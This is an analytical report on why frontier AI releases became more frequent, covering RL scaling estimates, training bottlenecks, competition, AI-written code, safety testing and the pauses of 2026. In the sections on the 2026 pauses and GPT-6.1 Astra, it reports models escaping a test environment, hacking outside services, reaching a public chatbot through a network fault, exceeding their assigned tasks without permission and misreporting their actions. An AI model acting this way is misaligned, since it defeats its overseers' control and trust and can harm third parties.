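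These predictions are good, but they extend only two or three times beyond the data, whereas the increase from o1 to o3 was tenfold. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve does not predict performance on other kinds of work. Longer runs repeated the same problems, so a developer that keeps adding new ones might not have the same ceiling.

The formula is still useful for choosing a method before an expensive run. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices mainly change how fast a model approaches its ceiling, while others change the ceiling. In their starting recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers, or using more problems in each step, slowed progress at first but led to a better model in the end. A developer in a hurry could therefore pick a method that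 looks best after a short run but does worse in a longer one. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a better base model reduces the compute this stage needs.

Most runs may end before the ceiling matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the flat part of the curve usually appears very late, and compares the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

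R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref),

where *b* is the slope and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Under this formula, every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. Both formulas fitted the measured results almost perfectly. Both also predicted mathematics scores well up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable for programming and planning, where training was noisier.

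### How much a model can learn from each attempt

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently. He compares how much information a model receives from each stage of training.

In pretraining, the model receives the correct token after each prediction. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but the earlier text makes most tokens fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole answer and then receives at most one bit, for whether it succeeded. For a 10,000-token answer, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a task that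 takes a million tokens, it is at least three million times less.

Even one bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in the result is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, 0.47 bits when *p* is 0.1, and only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.01. *Bits per sample*, an essay on the same subject, separates the two problems:

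bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

When attempts are longer, a developer can run fewer of them with the same compute, and the model learns less from each attempt when the task is very hard or very easy.

Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and that a model may not absorb all the information in its pretraining data. Much of that information is also nearly useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, while knowing whether a program works is nearly always useful. A developer can give the model more information per attempt by awarding partial credit. R1-Zero improved greatly with 3.8% as much compute as V3's pretraining used, which illustrates that bits are a poor measure of usefulness.

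The argument also doesn't show that returns get worse as compute grows. If reinforcement learning always needed 30,000 times as much compute per bit, every gain would require more compute, but the next tenfold increase could still help as much as the last. Returns would fall only if that multiple grew during training. It may well grow, because answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did, and each still receives a single score.

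Ord argues that reasoning models succeed because reinforcement learning teaches a few skills deeply, whereas pretraining improves thousands of unrelated skills at once. If he is right, a release based mainly on reinforcement learning may be much better at the tasks its developer chose and hardly better at anything else.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord bases his claim about scaling on different evidence. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against test-time compute, each covering a hundredfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the later version of Ord's essay, includes a copy with relative numbers that confirm the range. A third chart, from the o3 launch, covers a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning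 across o1 and o3.

Ord concludes that raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much test-time compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The table shows the same calculation with the scores he read from the charts.

| What OpenAI increased | Score | Increase in compute | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute, o1 | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
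| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | About 4,300 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | About 7,400 times |

His 10,000 is rounded because he treats the slope for reinforcement learning as exactly half the other slope. The main finding still holds, because on these charts a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. OpenAI's comparison of o1 and o3 at different answer lengths shows a similar threefold advantage.

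Ord also notes that GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning it used for GPT-5. The tenfold figure comes from the pattern Ord is trying to test, so this comparison can't confirm that pattern.

Reinforcement learning's poor scaling slope mattered little while it used little compute. In Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. That 9% increase gave OpenAI the same benefit as tripling the length of every answer, which would have tripled the cost of serving customers. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same benefit requires 5.5 times as much total training compute. In his October 2025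 essay, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended, and in the November version he allowed for "another jump or two".

He also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This figure is much weaker. It assumes that 100 times more pretraining is equivalent to 1,000 times more test-time compute, and one of his two sources for that ratio is a study of board games. He then doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, because the slope for reinforcement learning is shallower than the one for test-time compute. If better methods made the two slopes equal, the estimate would fall to a thousand times as much.

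Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that such improvements are plausible. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also argues that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was a tiny part of the budget, and that slopes estimated from so few points should be treated with caution.

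The reply accepts that gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers, but disputes that the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five to ten times a year, though benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models.

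More test-time compute also cannot always substitute for training. Epoch AI notes that earlier models could not do some tasks, including many of METR's, however long they worked. Ord's exchange rate between extra tokens and a tenfold increase in training therefore applies only to tasks the older model could already do.

Ord's reading of the charts is sound for mathematics in OpenAI's early reasoning models, and his warning about cost follows from simple arithmetic. His prediction that this kind of scaling was nearly over depends on methods staying as they were in 2024 and early 2025, which is unlikely.

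### Why long tasks slow training down

Compute is not the only limit, because a model can't learn from an attempt until it finishes. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a batch of attempts, the developer waits for the slowest one, and training then updates the parameters before the next batch starts:

run time = number of updates × (time for the longest attempt + time for the update).

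If each attempt takes five hours and the run needs 500 updates, waiting for attempts alone takes 2,500 hours, or about 104 days. Extra chips let the model make more attempts at once, but they do little to shorten a single attempt, since each token depends on the ones before it. Five hours is a reasonable length for an agent's attempt, because generating a million tokens at 55 tokens a second takes about that long, even before counting time spent waiting for software tests or web pages.

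DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without this problem, completing an update every 69 seconds on average. This was partly because it used each large batch of answers for 16 updates, so it needed a new batch only about every 18 minutes. If each attempt took five hours, the same approach would cut the waiting time for 500 updates from 104 days to less than seven.

Asynchronous training goes further by generating answers and updating the model at the same time. In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate answers and the other 16 to train. They compared DeepSeek's approach of reusing batches with a newer one called PipelineRL, which sends updated parameters to the generating GPUs as soon as they are ready, so the new version of the model continues any half-written answers. Both approaches reached about the same ceiling, but PipelineRL got there with much less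 compute because fewer chips sat idle.

The drawback of both approaches is stale data, meaning answers that may no longer resemble what the current model would write. With PipelineRL, several versions of the model can even contribute to a single answer. The ratio ρ in GRPO corrects for modest differences between versions, but the correction becomes unreliable as those differences grow. PipelineRL therefore makes the training GPUs wait if they get too many updates ahead. Khatri and colleagues got the best results with a limit of eight updates. With five-hour attempts, eight updates per attempt would cut the time for the 500 updates to about 13 days at best. However, they found that limit using mathematics answers of at most about 14,000 tokens, and it may not suit an agent that works for hours.

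When training V3.2, DeepSeek discarded a wrong answer if the current model's probabilities for it had moved too far from those of the version that generated it. DeepSeek kept correct answers that were similarly out of date, but found that outdated wrong ones could mislead the model or make training unstable. Discarding an answer wastes the computing time used to generate it.

Another solution is to cut long attempts short. Khatri and colleagues interrupted answers that ran over a length limit and told the model to give its final answer. This keeps one slow attempt from holding up the rest. But their models' performance leveled off at a higher point when they could write more, and a developer that wants an agent to handle day-long tasks can't train it only on short ones.

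### Whether longer runs delay releases

The release record up to August 2026 shows no clear delay. Every interval at OpenAI after GPT-5, and at Anthropic between February and June 2026, was shorter than the 104 days in the example. The runs could still have been long, because a developer with enough chips can start training the next version before it releases the current one. OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little about their training schedules for outsiders to tell whether a long run delayed a release, and a late release could have other causes, such as safety testing.

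A long run also doesn't have to delay a release. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already works, so the developer can test and release a checkpoint while training continues, much as the Olmo team did with versions 3 and 3.1. A developer could turn a run of 104 days into three monthly releases and one at the end, each with part of the gain. Rising costs would then reduce the improvement in each release before they made releases less frequent.

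The greater risk to the schedule is probably the repeated runs and testing around the main run. Ettinger and colleagues repeated each stage of Olmo 3's post-training several times, because there is less theory to guide it than for pretraining and the best settings depend on the base model. Testing also took a larger share of the compute than in pretraining, because reasoning models write long answers. A developer can afford these repetitions when a run costs 4% as much as pretraining, but if it costs as much as pretraining, the developer can't try several full-size versions and release the best one. It has to experiment on small models, predict the result and commit to one large run, which is why developers came to spend so long preparing for pretraining.

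## Competition, AI-written code and safety testing as other influences on release timing

Developers can wait months to release a better model after training it. Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. Anthropic released Claude 4.7 and Claude 4.8 in the meantime. Claude Fable 5 came out only twelve days after Claude 4.8, probably more because the hold had ended than because training was fast.

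Let R be the date on which a model is good enough to release, and D the time the company then waits, whether for testing or for commercial reasons. The interval between two releases is

(R₂ − R₁) + (D₂ − D₁).

If a company always waits the same length of time before releasing a finished model, the wait doesn't affect the time between releases. Shortening the wait affects it only temporarily. Suppose three models are ready in months 0, 6 and 12, and the company waits six months before releasing the first but only one month before releasing each of the others. The releases come in months 6, 7 and 13. The first interval is one month, but the next is six months again, so the company has to get models ready more often if it wants to keep releasing them more often.

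However, the company itself decides what counts as "good enough". A company that settles for smaller gains will have models ready more often without developing them any faster. Testing can also limit how often a company releases models if it can test only one at a time.

### Competition

OpenAI already had rivals when its model releases were far apart. Anthropic released the first Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o the day before Google's developer conference in May 2024. Rivals' schedules may have influenced those dates, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were 426 days apart.

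Competition became much closer afterwards. A company that can expect to lead Epoch AI's ranking for only about seven weeks has more to lose by waiting. But frequent releases by rivals also made the leads this short, so the length of a lead and the frequency of releases partly measure the same thing.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it on X and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". His post is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to move faster. OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so its release on 31 January is weak evidence that the company did speed up.

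OpenAI changed its plans more clearly that spring. In February, Altman said that the company would include o3 in GPT-5 and not release it separately. On 4 April he reversed this, turning one planned release into two, and o3 came out twelve days later, 113 days before GPT-5. Altman said that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had expected, that combining everything was harder than it had thought, and that it needed enough computing capacity for the demand. Competition may have mattered too, although he didn't mention it.

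The evidence that OpenAI timed a release in response to a competitor is stronger for GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had brought GPT-5.2's release forward from later in December. OpenAI released it on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing it that week, and that the model had been in development for many months.

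Even if the press account is right, OpenAI moved the release forward by at most 20 days, since the original date was also in December. GPT-5.2 came out 28 days after GPT-5.1, so the interval would otherwise have been at most 48 days, still far shorter than any between OpenAI's numbered models before 2025. Moving one release forward also lengthens the next interval by the same amount, unless the next model comes out earlier too.

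### AI-written code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the figure at well over 30%. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to company figures repeated in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits, according to Anthropic.

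The growth of AI-written code coincided more closely with more frequent releases at Anthropic than at Google. Anthropic's releases became more frequent only in the year to August 2026, when Claude was writing much more of the company's code. Google's releases also became more frequent only in that year, but AI was already writing a substantial share of its code in late 2024. Other things changed at both companies over the same period.

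The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of time saved. It includes code a programmer would have finished in seconds, code that takes longer to check than to write, and code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. In June 2025, when AI was writing around a third of Google's code, Pichai estimated that it had made the company's engineering only about 10% faster.

METR found an even wider gap between use and benefit in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and later ones are much better, so the result is weak evidence about 2026. But it shows that programmers can use AI heavily and believe it helps without saving time.

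Writing code is also only part of developing a model. If it takes up a fraction *f* of a project and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If coding is 30% of the work and AI makes it three times as fast, a twelve-month project takes 9.6 months, which is 1.25 times as fast overall. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would take 8.4 months. Faster coding can double the overall speed only if coding is at least half the work. AI could shorten the year of preparation that preceded GPT-4.5's main training run, but the length of the run itself depends mostly on chips.

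AI can also help with research in ways other than writing code, such as designing experiments and analysing results, so measuring progress directly is more useful than measuring the share of code AI writes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. The company was assessing its own work, and a smaller acceleration could still be valuable. But even doubling the pace would have cut the 426 days between GPT-4 and GPT-4o only to 213, still much longer than the average of 56 days between releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

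The effect could become larger. GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). But Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under that requirement, a company that trained a new frontier model every two months would always do this research with an older one.

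### Shorter safety testing

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models for dangerous capabilities, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

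Both accounts can be true, because automated tests save time but may miss a danger that people discover only after two months with a model. A new version of an existing model may also need less testing than a new base model, because testers already know where to look for problems.

Testing had become shorter before the period the newspaper described. According to OpenAI's o1 system card, outside experts had access to the o1 series for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September. The experts worked with snapshots from different stages of training, so testing overlapped with development and added less than six weeks to the wait before release.

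Cutting testing from six months to six weeks would bring one release forward by about four and a half months. Later intervals would get shorter only if testing time kept falling, and once it is down to a week, there is little left to cut. But a company that tests one model at a time, for six months each, can't release more than two a year. OpenAI had to test faster, or test several models at once, to release a new one every two months.

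### The pauses in 2026

Safety requirements can also interrupt training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in its next model, Astra. A model at this level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

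OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's safety rules, requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches the "High" capability level. For a model that reaches the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These requirements can therefore delay a more capable model's training as well as its release.

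The table shows the main training and release pauses and where each stood by 30 November 2026.

| Company | What stopped | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Ended |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models | From 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
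| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks after incidents disclosed in July | Most training had resumed by 1 September, but some environments were still paused |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Delayed from November to January | Still delayed |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | Still paused |

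OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that smaller training runs continued in August while the largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, but that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". GPT-6 Astra still began rolling out on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6, which was the average interval for the GPT-5 series. It might have come out sooner without the pause.

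The September pause began after a model in training, which was supposed to be offline, used a network fault to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI said training resumed 11 days after the pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

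Permanent safeguards may add more time than these short pauses. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute that a monitored model uses to generate its attempts. If the monitoring draws on the same fixed supply of chips, a run that spends 30 days generating attempts would take 36. Faster chips or more efficient monitoring could shorten the delay, but it would recur with every such run. OpenAI has also kept frontier training off the live internet since October. Its models practise on stored copies of web pages instead, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

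### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. The September incident involved a different model.

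According to Mint, Jain also said that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Developers could face the same trade-off again as they train models to work alone for longer.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 had come out in October as planned, it would have split that interval in two, with the first part lasting 28 to 58 days. Cancelling GPT-6.1 therefore made OpenAI's releases less frequent than planned, but 75 days is still within the GPT-5 series' range of 28 to 98 days.

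Cancelling GPT-6.1 may have affected customers less than it seems. GPT-6.2 arrived 50 days after the news, and OpenAI could have reused much of the work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* relays The Wall Street Journal's view that the cancellation was one of the clearest signs that misbehaving agents could slow the industry. That may be right, but one skipped version isn't enough to show a slowdown.

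### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

Anthropic's latest delay affects an earlier stage, pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's statement that the company had postponed that stage for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

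Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is short compared with the time between base models, about a tenth of the 420 days between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic can keep improving its existing base models in the meantime, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, after deciding on the delay.

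Two of Anthropic's other measures could affect public releases sooner. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models, and Freedom Bunker says the pause will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, and that earlier transfers came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. These moves would leave fewer people for the work that makes frequent releases possible.

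Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. But the blog accepts that the company probably changed its schedule, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outsiders still can't tell whether the work would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

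### Comparing the explanations

Competition alone could make releases more frequent, because a company can always divide its progress into smaller updates, but it could not ensure that each update was a real improvement. OpenAI's early updates to GPT-4 brought very little gain, whereas the versions after GPT-5 added up to a much better model in eleven months. OpenAI needed a way to improve its models without starting again each time to make that progress.

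Cheap post-training is the most likely source of those improvements, at least until GPT-5.2. Kourabi and Patel (2026) claim in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and they attribute major gains to more reinforcement learning. They are outside analysts, and OpenAI has not confirmed the claim. If they are right, OpenAI would have had much less to release between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 without reasoning RL, even under the same competition.

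The differences between companies also suggest that post-training triggered the faster releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all competing in the year to August 2025, but only OpenAI's count of numbered models jumped, from one to five. OpenAI was the first of the three to release a reasoning model. This is weak evidence, because it covers only three companies and OpenAI's five releases include GPT-4.5, a new base model.

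AI-assisted development can speed up both pretraining and later stages, so it does not depend on cheap post-training. But the measured speedup is too small to explain most of the change in release intervals, and AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code when OpenAI's intervals first shortened. AI assistance works well with post-training because a programmer who tests an idea in a short run gets an answer in days and can quickly use AI to write the next experiment, whereas saving a week of coding matters less when the next run takes three months.

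Faster testing could bring a finished model out sooner, but developers still had to produce the next one. It probably helped make monthly releases possible once they had enough new versions to test. The stricter requirements of 2026 delayed releases, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay despite competition. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

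These causes affect one another, so it is impossible to give each one a percentage. Competition encourages companies to spend more on reinforcement learning, use AI to write code and finish testing sooner. Reasoning RL makes the models better at programming, which may speed up the next round of development. To separate these effects, researchers would need to know when each model was good enough to release, how long its tests took and when the company first planned to launch it. Companies rarely publish any of this, so a short interval between two releases could mean that the second model was quick to develop or that the company had held back the first.
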